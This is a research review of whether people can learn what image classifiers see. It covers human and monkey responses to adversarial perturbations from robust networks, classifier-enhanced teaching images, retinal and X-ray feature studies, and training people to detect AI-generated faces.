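The study included 119 people recruited online. On each trial, they saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. Some alterations pushed the network away from the correct label and towards any wrong one. Others pushed it towards a specific wrong label, which a random guess among the nine labels would match about 11% of the time.

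| Training of the network that guided the change | Answers that left the original category | Answers that matched a chosen target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | hardly affected | no effect |
| Budget of 1.0 | fewer than with 3.0 | weak effect |
| Budget of 3.0 | about 90% at a change of 30 | about 60% at a change of 30 |
| Budget of 10.0 | fewer than with 3.0 for the same size of change | about 60% at a change of 30 |

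The networks trained at 3.0 and 10.0 were clearly better guides to human vision than the one trained at 1.0. The 3.0 network needed slightly smaller changes than the 10.0 network to start steering people towards a target, which fits the finding by Srinivas and colleagues that robustness has a useful range. The 1.0 network steered people less efficiently than partly blending in a photograph of the target.

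None of this required training the participants, who received feedback only on unaltered pictures. The results were much the same whether a picture was shown for 100 or 800 milliseconds. People were still harder to fool than a second robust network that was not used to make the pictures. Disrupting their answers equally often took about twice as large a change.

These changes are easy to see, though. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) pointed out that an attacker with a total budget above about 20 can fool people by pasting in a picture of the target. A budget of 30 is enough to change every value in a patch of 60 by 60 pixels by about 74 grey levels, which would let an attacker draw a small frog. "Frog" would then be a reasonable description of the picture.

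Gaziv and colleagues included one control for this. They blended photographs of the target into the original at the same budgets, and people's answers did not change. The robust networks therefore used the budget far more efficiently than blending did, but the study did not compare them with a small pasted object. The results are strong evidence that robust networks and people respond to many of the same visible features, but weaker evidence that human vision has hidden flaws like those of ordinary networks.

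Elsayed and colleagues allowed a total change of up to 48.7, more than Gaziv and colleagues needed, yet the effect on people was much smaller. The tasks differed, but the choice of network probably explains much of the contrast, since Elsayed and colleagues used only ordinary networks. In 2025, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* found a similar difference among networks that serve as models of the brain. It reports that perturbations from standard models were uninterpretable noise, while those from robust models had to be larger but carried over reliably to other models.

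### Monkey neurons and changes that people miss

People might fail to notice small perturbations because the signal never gets far into the visual system. Guo and colleagues tested this by recording from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Neurons there respond to complex features such as faces and hands.

The researchers fitted a robust network to predict the responses at 21 recording sites in the monkey's brain. They then used the network to design a perturbation for each site, showed the monkey the original and altered images, and retrained the network on the recorded responses. They repeated this over six days, after which perturbations with a total size of 1 changed the responses 2.7 times as much as those from the second day.

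To compare neurons with a network's units, the researchers divided the average change in response by the normal variation in response across ordinary photographs. Units in an ordinary ResNet50 were about ten times as sensitive as the neurons. Units in networks adversarially trained with a budget of 3 were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The neurons may be more sensitive than these measurements suggest, because the researchers had to use an imperfect stand-in to attack them but could attack the artificial networks directly.

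A very small perturbation, of about 2.5, was enough on average to make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as to one from its favourite. At a perturbation of 10, the sites fired about 310 times a second, compared with 216 for pictures from their favourite categories. The altered pictures usually did not look like those categories.

The researchers then asked 50 people whether two images, shown for a tenth of a second each, were identical. Half the pairs were identical. With a perturbation of size 1, which would come to about two thirds of a grey level per value if spread evenly, people were right 51% of the time. They were paying attention, since they scored 97.4% on pairs of obviously different pictures.

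If human neurons resemble monkey neurons, the signal from a change that people cannot report may therefore reach a late stage of vision. Like the results of Veerabadran and colleagues, this suggests that the limits of the eye do not rule out learning. But each perturbation targeted a single site, and the brain presumably recognises objects from the activity of many neurons. Guo and colleagues suggest that an unknown process may correct the errors of individual neurons. If so, practice would have to recover information that the brain normally filters out, and nobody has tested whether it can.

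### What people see in the corner of the eye

Another way to compare a network with human vision is to look at which details each discards. In *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, Harrington and Deza (2022) adjusted random noise until a network represented it almost the same way as a chosen photograph. If people also confuse the resulting image with the photograph, they and the network may be discarding similar details.

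The image from an ordinary network looked nothing like the original, while the image from a robust network kept the rough layout of the object but scrambled the local texture. People looking straight at this second image can tell it from the original. The researchers suspected that they could not do so in peripheral vision, which seems to summarise texture over small regions without keeping every detail in its place.

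Twelve people did two tasks while looking at the centre of the screen. In one, three images appeared away from the centre and they picked the odd one out. In the other, they saw an image at the centre and then chose which of two images away from the centre matched it. They could tell the ordinary network's images from the photographs almost perfectly at every distance from the centre. With the robust network's images, their performance fell steadily with distance and was close to chance at slightly more than 30 degrees.

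The ordinary network is a weak comparison because its images look like noise, which anyone can tell from a photograph. Almost any reasonable likeness of a photograph would also become harder to distinguish from it further from the centre of vision. The researchers made a better comparison using images from an established model of peripheral vision, matched to the robust images for overall distortion. Performance on these fell in much the same way. Robust networks may therefore keep roughly the information that people keep in peripheral vision, such as coarse shape and local texture, but they could still differ greatly from people in how they recognise an object seen directly.

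### Features hidden in ordinary perturbations

Ordinary networks also respond to some features that people can recognise, although a single adversarial perturbation rarely shows them. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* attributes this to noise that differs between networks and to each network having learned only some of an object's features. Averaging the perturbations from many networks should therefore cancel the noise and fill in the missing features.

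The researchers took 200 photographs from 20 ImageNet categories. For each photograph, they made ten copies with a little random noise and attacked each copy on each of 270 networks. They averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations and stretched the contrast to make the average visible. It was often a recognisable negative of the object, such as the outline of a shark. Adding this negative to the photograph weakens the features that identify the shark.

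To measure recognition, they divided the 200 averaged perturbations into four sets and had twelve people label each set, choosing from the 20 categories. Average accuracy was 80.7% after they dropped the best and worst scores in each set, compared with 5% for guessing. They tested people on only one type of attack and did not show them perturbations from single networks. A separate network correctly labelled 56% of the averaged perturbations but only 5.5% of those from a single network.

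The averaged perturbations were also better at fooling networks. At equal strength, perturbations from one network lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 63.3%, while the averaged ones lowered it to 13.2%. Most of this effect came from the part of the perturbation inside the object's outline. Across three types of attack, that part alone lowered accuracy to 32–37%, while the background part left it above 60%.

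This supports the idea that recognisable features are part of what makes ordinary perturbations work. It is weaker evidence that people could learn to read those perturbations. If the noise were independent across the 270 networks, averaging would reduce it about sixteenfold (the square root of 270), so a shape that is obvious in the average could be too faint to see in a single perturbation. The average also shows features that the networks share, which may not be the ones any single network relies on most.

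The label that people recovered was also the true one, which they could have read from the photograph. To predict the false label, they would need to see features of the target category, and these emerged less clearly. When the attack pushed a hen towards "cock", the averaged perturbation enlarged and reddened the comb, and a Siamese cat pushed towards "tiger" gained stripes. With unrelated categories, such as a car and a snake, the changes differed between networks and the features tended to cancel out.

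### Changing the classifier, and what it costs

Developers can partly close the gap by changing the classifier. People barely respond to perturbations made with an ordinary network, but they change most of their answers when the perturbations come from a robust network trained at a budget of 3.0. No known way of training people has nearly as large an effect.

But adversarial training doesn't teach people to see what an ordinary classifier sees. It brings the network closer to human vision largely by making it ignore faint patterns, including predictive ones that people might have wanted to learn. It also doesn't help someone who has to anticipate the errors of an ordinary classifier already in use.

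Giving up those patterns can reduce accuracy, as it would for the classifier that combined shape with the average brightness of 10,000 pixels. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this tradeoff between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable for a similar dataset, in which the robust feature alone predicts the correct label 95% of the time. If a classifier reaches 99% accuracy on such data, a suitable attack can reduce its accuracy to 19% or less.

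Real networks show a similar trade-off. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, 30 networks trained to resist small per-pixel changes were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs than ordinary networks of the same design. The gap may be larger in practice, because some of the ordinary networks were trained with older recipes. On CIFAR-10, the most robust network scored 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.3% under attack, while the best ordinary network scored 99.5% on unaltered images.

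Robust classifiers trained with larger budgets are less accurate on ordinary photographs. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), the accuracy of ResNet50 fell from 75.8% at the smallest l2 budget to 56.1% at the largest. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that networks trained at low budgets keep nearly normal accuracy and still have gradients that look meaningful. But results at a budget of 1.0 were weak in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, which suggests that a meaningful-looking gradient is not enough to change people's answers much.

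The trade-off may not be permanent. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that images from different categories in standard collections are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. On this view, robust classifiers lose accuracy because of current training methods, not because of the images.

### Whether newer models see more like people

For years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted the activity of primate neurons better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this trend has reversed. The match with neurons in the inferior temporal cortex improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Above that accuracy, the match got worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network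 that outperforms people on ImageNet, matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

They found the same pattern in the parts of an image that matter for recognition. They compared the regions people had marked as most useful for identifying an object with the regions to which each network's answer was most sensitive. A ResNet50 with adversarial training came closest, accounting for about half of the variation in the human maps, and more accurate networks did worse. This comparison may favour robust networks somewhat, because it relies on gradients, which adversarial training makes less noisy.

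Other measures give the opposite result. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies repeatedly found that networks' decisions, and even their mistakes, became more like people's as accuracy rose. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which classifiers built from image generators had a human-like bias toward shape and made errors much like people's. Both sets of results can be true, since a network can give the same answers as a person while relying on different parts of the picture. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) likewise warns that larger models may predict neural responses better while working less like a brain.

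Greater robustness does not guarantee closer agreement with people either. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 robust classifiers on pictures designed to make other classifiers disagree. Neither size, ordinary accuracy nor accuracy under attack reliably predicted how well a classifier agreed with people. Pairs of these classifiers agreed only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with a person. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a network's answers only for images close to the training photographs. For other images, nothing in the method makes the network draw the line between a lion and a race car where people do.

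Developers can train more directly for agreement with people. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the regions that people had marked, the networks matched the monkey neurons better and responded to adversarial attacks more like people do. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes related methods that adjust a network to match human judgements of which images look alike. One of these methods maintains or slightly improves the network's performance on other tasks, so making a network more human-like does not always bring the loss of performance that comes with adversarial training.

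## Whether people can be taught a classifier's features with enhanced images or verified explanations

If the translation view is right, people who study a classifier's features in visible form will then do better on ordinary images. Talbot and colleagues tested this by altering the practice images. Delavari and colleagues instead found differences with a network's help and explained them to people.

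### Choosing and sharpening the examples

Computer scientists were already designing lessons for people before either study. In machine teaching, the teacher knows the right answers and searches for the examples that will best lead a learner to them, which reverses the usual problem of machine learning. Most early work with human learners focused on choosing which images to show. In 2014, Singla and colleagues proposed a method that picked the examples expected to reduce a learner's errors most, and in 2015 Johns and colleagues adapted the choice to each learner's progress. In 2018, Mac Aodha and colleagues added heat maps to show learners which parts of an image mattered to a network. Heat maps show people where to look but not what to look for, so Talbot and colleagues tried to supply that information with L-WISE, which uses a robust classifier to rank the practice images and alter them.

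1. The researchers train a robust ResNet50 on the categories that people will learn.
2. For each image, they note the raw score that the classifier gives to the correct category. They rank the images in each category from the highest score (easiest) to the lowest (hardest).
3. They change the pixels to raise the correct category's score and lower the average score of the others, keeping the total (l2) change within a budget ε.
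4. Learners start with easy, strongly enhanced images. Both aids fade as practice goes on, and the last quarter uses unaltered images of any difficulty.

Step 3 is an adversarial attack in reverse. It looks for the change δ that maximises

S_correct(x + δ) − average of S_other(x + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where S is the classifier's score. Practice consisted of eight blocks of 16 images. The first block drew on the easiest 10% of images, and the range widened by 15 percentage points per block until it covered all of them. The budget started at 8, which would come to about 5 grey levels per value if spread evenly, and halved with each block until it dropped to zero for the last two. By the fourth block it was only 1, and Guo and colleagues found that people could not detect perturbations of that size in briefly shown images. The enhancement therefore probably did most of its work in the first 48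 trials.

Before using enhanced images for teaching, the researchers checked that people found them easier to recognise. Sixty-two people saw photographs of familiar animals for 17 milliseconds each and chose among 16 names. They correctly identified 75% of the original photographs and 84% of those enhanced with a budget of 20. Three standard tools for improving contrast and lighting made no significant difference, although they changed the pixels more. Enhancement with an ordinary classifier also had almost no effect.

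The learning experiments used four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion and two kinds of growth in colon tissue, one benign and one precancerous. Names from Greek mythology, such as "Ajax" and "Leda", replaced the real names of the moths and lesions to avoid giving clues. Participants learned the correct answer after each practice image. They then classified 40 new, unaltered images without feedback. A comparison group did the same number of practice trials with randomly chosen, unaltered images.

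| Task | Chance | Ordinary practice | L-WISE | Relative gain above chance | Practice time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moths | 25% | 47% | 60% | 57.6% | 14.0 → 11.1 minutes |
| Skin lesions | 25% | 38% | 47% | 72.3% | 13.5 → 10.5 minutes |
| Colon tissue | 50% | about 64% | about 68% | 33.1% | 22% shorter |

Talbot and colleagues summarise these results as gains of 33% to 72%. The percentages are relative to how far the comparison group had risen above chance:

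relative gain = (accuracy with L-WISE − accuracy without) / (accuracy without − chance)

For the moths, L-WISE added 13 percentage points to accuracy that was 22 points above chance, a relative gain of 57.6% (calculated from unrounded scores). The relative gain was largest for skin lesions because people had learned so little about them from ordinary practice. Accuracy improved by 9 percentage points for skin lesions and only about 4 for colon tissue. After L-WISE, people still misclassified more than half of the skin lesions.

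In the colon task, people with L-WISE recognised more of the precancerous growths (70% instead of 66%) and more of the benign ones (66% instead of 61%), so they had not just become more inclined to call a growth precancerous. Their sensitivity (d-prime) rose from about 0.69 to about 0.94. People with L-WISE also finished practice in 20% to 23% less time in the three tasks. Everyone did the same number of trials, but those with L-WISE completed each one faster, presumably because clearer images take less time to judge.

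People who were struggling may have been more likely to quit the ordinary practice given to the comparison group. That group accounted for six of the nine people who withdrew from the moth experiment and six of the 13 who withdrew from the skin-lesion experiment. Nobody in the full L-WISE group withdrew from the skin-lesion experiment. If the people who left the comparison group were its weaker learners, its scores are too high and the benefit of L-WISE is slightly larger than it appears.

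### Whether the enhancement was necessary

L-WISE both enhances the practice images and selects which ones to show. To separate the effects, the researchers gave other groups only enhancement or only selection. They also shuffled the practice images to test whether going from easy to hard helped.

| Practice images | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, strongest first | 58% | 45% |
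| Enhanced, shuffled | 53% | 39% |
| Selected, easiest first | 49% | 44% |
| Selected, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| L-WISE (both aids) | 60% | 47% |

Enhancement alone produced most of the benefit, as long as it was gradually reduced. When strongly and weakly enhanced images came in random order, the benefit was smaller for moths and not statistically significant for skin lesions. People could use what they learned from altered images on unaltered ones, which is good evidence for the translation view.

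However, a shuffled selection of easy, unaltered images worked just as well. Learners given L-WISE scored slightly higher than those given either aid alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. For these categories, well-chosen ordinary photographs can largely replace the altered ones, though people still need a robust classifier or some other guide to find the clear examples.

Both aids may work by making the relevant features clearer and removing distractions. Talbot and colleagues point to the dot on each wing of the moth *Idaea biselata*, which the enhancement enlarged, and to the irregular borders and varied colours of melanoma. Specialists already use these features to identify the moth and the disease, so the classifier helped beginners find known features rather than showing people a new pattern. The wing dots may not have helped much. People trained with L-WISE recognised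 42% of *biselata* moths, compared with 36% after ordinary practice, whereas for *Idaea seriata* the figures were 63% and 43%. However, the study was too small to compare individual species reliably.

Stronger enhancement can do harm. In a pilot with skin lesions, the enhancement budget started at 20 and fell steadily. Accuracy dropped suddenly when the enhancement ended, and the group did no better on the final test than people who had practised on ordinary images. The researchers suspect that these learners had come to rely on exaggerated features and missed the fainter ones in real images. Strongly enhanced benign moles tended to become smooth, uniform blobs, which makes the contrast with melanoma obvious but hides how varied real moles are. The method can also add things to an image, and in one photograph of an antelope it added what looked like a second antelope in the foreground.

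No group in the learning experiments practised on images enhanced with an ordinary classifier or a standard contrast tool. The animal test suggests that neither would have helped, but recognising a familiar animal at a glance is a different task from learning a new category.

### Watching one category turn into another

A later method lets learners compare two versions of the same image. In *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) turned a picture of one category into its nearest equivalent in another and showed people the transition as a video. A learner might watch a monarch butterfly become a viceroy, a very similar-looking species, while its pose and background stayed much the same.

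The method starts from a network that summarises any picture as a list of numbers, c. The program averages these lists over each category and adds the difference between the averages to the summary of a single picture:

new c = c + ω × (average of target category − average of original category)

The number ω sets the strength of the change. An image generator then redraws the picture from the new summary. It starts from the noise pattern that would have reproduced the original, which keeps the individual recognisable.

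Thirty people, in three groups of ten, studied for three minutes and then labelled 50 images. One group saw ordinary, unmatched images, another saw videos made with the best rival editing method, and the third saw videos made with the new method.

| Study material | Butterflies | Simulated black holes |
|---|---|---|
| Unmatched images | 61.6% | 78.6% |
| Videos from the rival method | 62.8% | 77.2% |
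| Videos from the new method | 87.8% | 90.8% |

The rival videos were no better than ordinary images, so animation alone doesn't explain the improvement. The content of the edits seems to matter. For example, only the new method reliably added the dark line that crosses a viceroy's wing.

The black holes are the more interesting case because astronomers had no established verbal description of how the two types look different, so people learned a distinction that experts had not taught them. The types come from simulations with different magnetic conditions, and the videos showed differences in the brightness of a ring of light and the evenness of the surrounding wisps. The size of the benefit is uncertain, though, because each group had only ten people.

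These features came from differences between category averages, not from a classifier trained to separate the two types. Chiquier and colleagues used classifiers only to check that the edits changed the label. Their results support the idea that a visual translation helps people learn, but are weaker evidence about whether it conveys what a given classifier uses. The edits can also reproduce biases in the image collection. When the program turned one species of wild grass into another from a wetter climate, it changed the background more than the plant.

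### Turning a network's clues into tested explanations

Delavari and colleagues wanted to teach people to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors could not already do. They trained an ordinary network on the task and examined it with two tools. One produced heat maps of the regions that most influenced the network's answer, and the other altered a photograph to make the network more confident that the eye was male or female.

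The heat maps highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Photographs altered towards "male" gained tube-like structures resembling thick vessels, and their discs had sharper edges. In photographs altered towards "female", the discs faded. The researchers used these pictures to form hypotheses, not as explanations, and then measured real eyes.

They wrote down 14 hypotheses, for example that male eyes have more vessel branches or a larger optic disc. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs and kept nine. They tested those nine on another 400 photographs, correcting for running several tests at once, and five held up. The network had not trained on any of these 500 photographs. The table gives the size of each difference between male and female eyes in standard deviations.

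| Feature | In 100 photographs | In 400 photographs | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches in males | 1.07 | 0.27 | yes |
| More nodes in the vessel network in males | 0.98 | 0.30 | yes |
| Greater total vessel length in males | 0.79 | 0.21 | yes |
| More vessel coverage in the upper quadrant nearer the temple in males | 0.61 | 0.19 | yes |
| Darker area around the optic disc in males | 0.35 | 0.24 | yes |
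| Larger optic disc in males | 0.71 | 0.12 | no |
| More vessel coverage over the whole retina in males | 0.59 | 0.01 | no |
| Larger vessel-free zone at the centre in females | 0.55 | 0.02 | no |
| More vessel coverage in the lower quadrant nearer the temple in males | 0.51 | 0.05 | no |

All nine differences shrank on the larger set, most by more than two thirds. In a small sample, only large differences stand out, and these are often partly due to chance. If the researchers had stopped after 100 photographs, they would have taught people to look at the size of the optic disc, which turned out to be of little or no use. The published figures also show a tenth difference, in vessel coverage near the centre of the retina, that met the usual threshold for significance in the 100 photographs, but the researchers did not retest it.

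They then taught the verified differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Training took about 15 minutes and consisted of a short illustrated presentation followed by 50 practice trials with feedback. On each trial, people saw one male and one female eye side by side and picked the male one. Before and after training, they took a 100-trial test of the same kind without feedback.

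| Group | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Before training, neither group did significantly better than chance. Afterwards, both were right about two thirds of the time. The ophthalmologists' improvement had an effect size of d = 2.63, which is their average gain (14 percentage points) divided by the spread of scores between people (about 5 points). The effect size is large because nearly everyone improved by a similar amount. They were still not very accurate after training, with a sensitivity (d-prime) of only about 0.58.

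Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an earlier study in which beginners learned to tell male from female day-old chicks, a skill that professionals take years to acquire. After researchers explained a simple distinguishing feature, the beginners performed about as well as the professionals. Finding the feature may be harder than learning to use it.

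The fall in accuracy between practice and the final test is harder to explain. Feedback comes after each answer, so it can't help with the image a person has just judged. The practice pairs may have been easier, or people may have applied the rules less consistently once nobody was correcting them.

### Whether people learned the network's features

The network did little better than the people it had helped to train. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.658 on one set of photographs and 0.728 on another. AUC is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen male eye a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen female eye, so it can be compared directly with accuracy on side-by-side pairs. Delavari and colleagues consider the similar scores consistent with people having learned everything extracted from the network.

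The evidence does not establish that people learned the network's features. The researchers verified that male and female eyes differ in five ways, but not that the network uses those differences. The altered photographs make it likely that the network responds to vessels in some way, though it may rely on an unidentified property of them. Two observers can also be equally accurate while relying on different features. A better test would check whether people and the network get the same pairs wrong, or whether the network's output changes when someone edits only the number of vessel branches in a photograph.

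A rough calculation suggests that people may not have relied only on the five features. In the 400 photographs, a program that counted nodes perfectly and always chose the eye with more of them would be right about 58% of the time. If all five features varied independently, the best combination of them would be right about 65% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because three of the features are closely related measures of how much the vessels branch, but people judging by eye scored 66%. They may have learned something else from the 50 practice trials, or the test photographs may have shown the differences more clearly.

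No group in this study practised with feedback but without the explanation, so its results cannot show how much the explanation contributed. An earlier study, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020), provides a little more evidence. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues trained a network that identified a person's sex from a retinal photograph correctly 82.9% of the time. They covered small parts of each photograph to see which ones changed the network's output, and this drew their attention to the area around the optic disc. After inspecting hundreds of photographs, they found that the angle between certain vessels differed between men and women.

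About 200 people then took an online tutorial on the angle, practised on 50 photographs with feedback and were tested on 50 more. Their average accuracy was 54%, reliably above chance but far below the network's. The best participants reached about 70%, and ophthalmologists did no better than the other participants.

The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest, because participants in the online quiz judged single photographs, which is harder than choosing between a male and a female eye. People with the sensitivity that Delavari and colleagues measured would be right about 61% of the time on single photographs. That is still better than the quiz result of 54%, and since both groups had 50 practice trials with feedback, the difference suggests that it matters which features people learn. Dieck and colleagues had also processed their photographs in a way that reduced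 colour differences between male and female retinas. If the quiz used the processed versions, its participants may have been less able to use overall brightness and colour.

On balance, people learned real features that a network had helped researchers find, but they probably learned only a small part of what networks can use. A network trained on about 174,000 retinal photographs reached an AUC of 0.93, and one trained on about 1.8 million reached 0.97. Dieck and colleagues concluded that some of the remaining features are unknown and may even be "unconceivable to us".

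The Vancouver group has since used its heat maps to study patients with diabetic eye disease. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks trained to identify these patients' sex, with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The networks relied mostly on the centre of the retina in women, and on the optic disc and outer vessels in men. But the researchers have not identified the specific features the networks used or tried to teach them to anyone.

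### Whether the skill lasts

None of these teaching experiments reports a test after a delay. L-WISE measured accuracy at the end of a single session, and participants in the butterfly and black-hole experiments took their test after three minutes of study. The retinal study reports only one test after training. No follow-up from 2025 or 2026 appears to have added a delayed test.

Testing people after a delay could change which method looks better. Within a week, people lost most of what they had learned about mammograms from feedback alone. They might remember a rule they can put into words, such as "the male eye has more branching vessels", for longer than an impression built up from examples, or at least be able to refresh it from a note. Enhanced images give people no such rule, so their benefit might fade sooner. Nobody has compared the two directly.

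L-WISE also drew its practice and test images from the same collections, so its results do not show whether the skill would transfer to images from another hospital's microscope or camera.

### A pattern that nobody has translated

A network can be accurate without giving researchers anything clear to teach. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treated as a social and legal category, not a biological one. The AUCs were 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays of various body parts, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Some of the test images came from hospitals that had not supplied training data. Radiologists widely believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from such images.

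The researchers tested many possible explanations. Body-mass index predicted race hardly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55, and patients' recorded diagnoses did little better, at 0.61 or below. A program that combined age, sex, disease and build reached only 0.65. Black patients have higher average bone density, but removing the brightest parts of chest X-rays, including bone, left the AUC at about 0.95. The networks also worked well when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment.

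The researchers also could not find the signal in any one place. A network could usually do almost as well with one ninth of a chest X-ray as with the whole image, and covering any single ninth made little difference. Networks still performed well after a filter removed all the anatomy a person could recognise, and they did better than chance on X-rays shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. For the retina, heat maps had given researchers a short list of structures to measure, but a signal spread across the whole image, in both fine and coarse detail, gives them no such list.

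Later studies have found partial explanations. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether an X-ray's grey levels carry information about race. They counted how many pixels had each level, which discards every shape in the picture, and found that the counts alone did carry such information. This could explain why small pieces of an X-ray are enough to identify race.

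*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) traces part of the networks' ability to recognise race to technical differences in how staff take and process the images. It also reports that correcting for these differences reduced a bias in which networks missed disease more often in underserved groups. To the extent that the pattern reflects these differences, it is an artefact in Buckner's sense, and a radiologist who learned it would be learning about X-ray settings as well as about bodies.

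*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) also tries to make such patterns visible, using an image generator that exaggerates, one at a time, the attributes that influence a medical classifier. A panel of medical, technical and social experts then discusses what each attribute might mean. The paper applies this method to eye photographs and chest X-rays, with race and sex among the categories. This method resembles the first stage of the retinal study because it produces candidate explanations that someone could then test and teach.

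Nobody appears to have tried to train radiologists to recognise the pattern, and they might be able to learn it. If it lies partly in the overall distribution of grey levels, people may pick it up from feedback, as they did with overall colour in *Feature blindness*. However, radiologists often adjust the brightness and contrast of an X-ray while reading it, which could hide the difference.

The reason to teach radiologists to see race in X-rays would be to help them supervise a network, not to diagnose patients. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the race study, warned that a network could use race to misclassify Black patients without radiologists being able to tell from the images. A hospital that records patients' race can check for this more directly by comparing the network's error rates between groups, even if it doesn't know which pattern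 the network uses.

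## Whether training people to spot AI-generated faces works and lasts

Psychologists have also trained people to tell AI-generated faces from photographs of real people, a difference they usually miss. Participants learn cues from some generated images and then try to use them on new ones, which is similar to noticing that someone has altered a photograph. But nobody changed these faces to make a classifier mislabel them, and the cues did not come from studying a classifier. Good results would therefore show that people can learn to recognise AI images, but not that they can see what classifiers see.

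The two main studies used faces from StyleGAN3, in which one network generates faces and a second is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. Training adjusts the first network until the second often misclassifies its faces as real. This removes many obvious flaws, so people have to rely on whatever differences remain.

### Five minutes on rendering errors

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, taught people to look for the flaws that StyleGAN3 still leaves in the faces it generates. They tested 664 people online, 381 with typical ability and 283 super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Each super-recogniser had scored at least two standard deviations above average (about the top 2% of people on any one test) on three or more tests of matching or remembering faces.

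The training took about five minutes. Participants saw six AI-generated faces, each with a note on what was wrong, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd join between the hair and the face. They then judged ten faces, found out after each one whether they were right, and looked at the flawed examples again. In the test, they called each new face "real" or "not real".

Typical participants identified 31% of the AI faces without training and 51% with it. Super-recognisers identified 41% and 64%. These hit rates don't measure how many real faces people mistook for AI-generated ones.

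The false-alarm rate F follows from two other figures that Gray and colleagues give. One is d-prime, and the other is the criterion c, which is positive when people lean towards answering "real":

z(F) = −c − d′/2

For untrained typical participants, z(F) = −0.342 + 0.245 = −0.097, so they called about 46% of the real faces fake. The table gives the same calculation for each group. The false-alarm rates are approximate because they come from group averages. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which other participants saw a real face and an AI face side by side and tried to pick the AI one.

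| Group | AI faces caught | Real faces called fake (calculated) | d-prime | Correct choices from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, untrained | 31% | 46% | −0.49 | 42% |
| Typical, trained | 51% | 51% | −0.07 | 48% |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 37% | 0.02 | 54% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 36% | 0.74 | 64% |

A d-prime below zero means that people called real faces fake more often than they called AI faces fake, an effect psychologists call AI hyperrealism. People who saw no difference would score about zero, so untrained people must notice some difference and misinterpret it.

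After training, typical participants caught 20 percentage points more of the AI faces and rejected only about 5 points more of the real ones, so they had not just become warier. Yet their d-prime rose only to about zero, which is chance level, and they did no better than chance with pairs either. Someone who switched to guessing would have improved just as much, so the participants may have stopped trusting a misleading impression without learning anything reliable to replace it. The super-recognisers gained a usable skill, because they caught many more AI faces without rejecting more real ones.

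Different people took part in each condition, so the study compares groups and doesn't measure anyone's improvement. The trained super-recognisers probably didn't do better because they were more skilled to begin with, since they scored slightly lower than the untrained ones on some of the face tests. The extra time people took is a more plausible explanation. Typical participants spent about 1.6 seconds on each face without training and 3.0 seconds with it, and the super-recognisers' time also nearly doubled. Among trained typical participants, those who took longer also tended to do better. No group received only feedback or only advice to slow down, so the notes about teeth and hair may not explain all of the difference.

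Gray and colleagues think that super-recognisers do not owe their advantage to spotting rendering errors. If they already used these errors, the training should have helped them less than it helped other people, but the gains were similar. It is unclear what they use instead, though research led by James Dunn, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, suggests that they are less likely to be misled by how familiar or memorable a face seems. According to TechSpot, his study compared 36 super-recognisers with 89 other people and found that super-recognisers had only a small advantage. Dolan (2026) reports in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* that some of the best detectors were not super-recognisers. Selecting people by their skill with real faces would therefore miss some of the best detectors.

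Other attempts to teach people about flaws have had mixed results. Gray and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Nightingale and Farid in which a short lesson and constant feedback raised accuracy by about 10%. In a 2023 study by Bray and colleagues, three kinds of training led to accuracy of about 60%, not reliably better than an untrained group's 51%. *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* (2025) reports that 237 people improved whether they studied visible flaws, saw how a generator makes synthetic faces from real ones, or did both.

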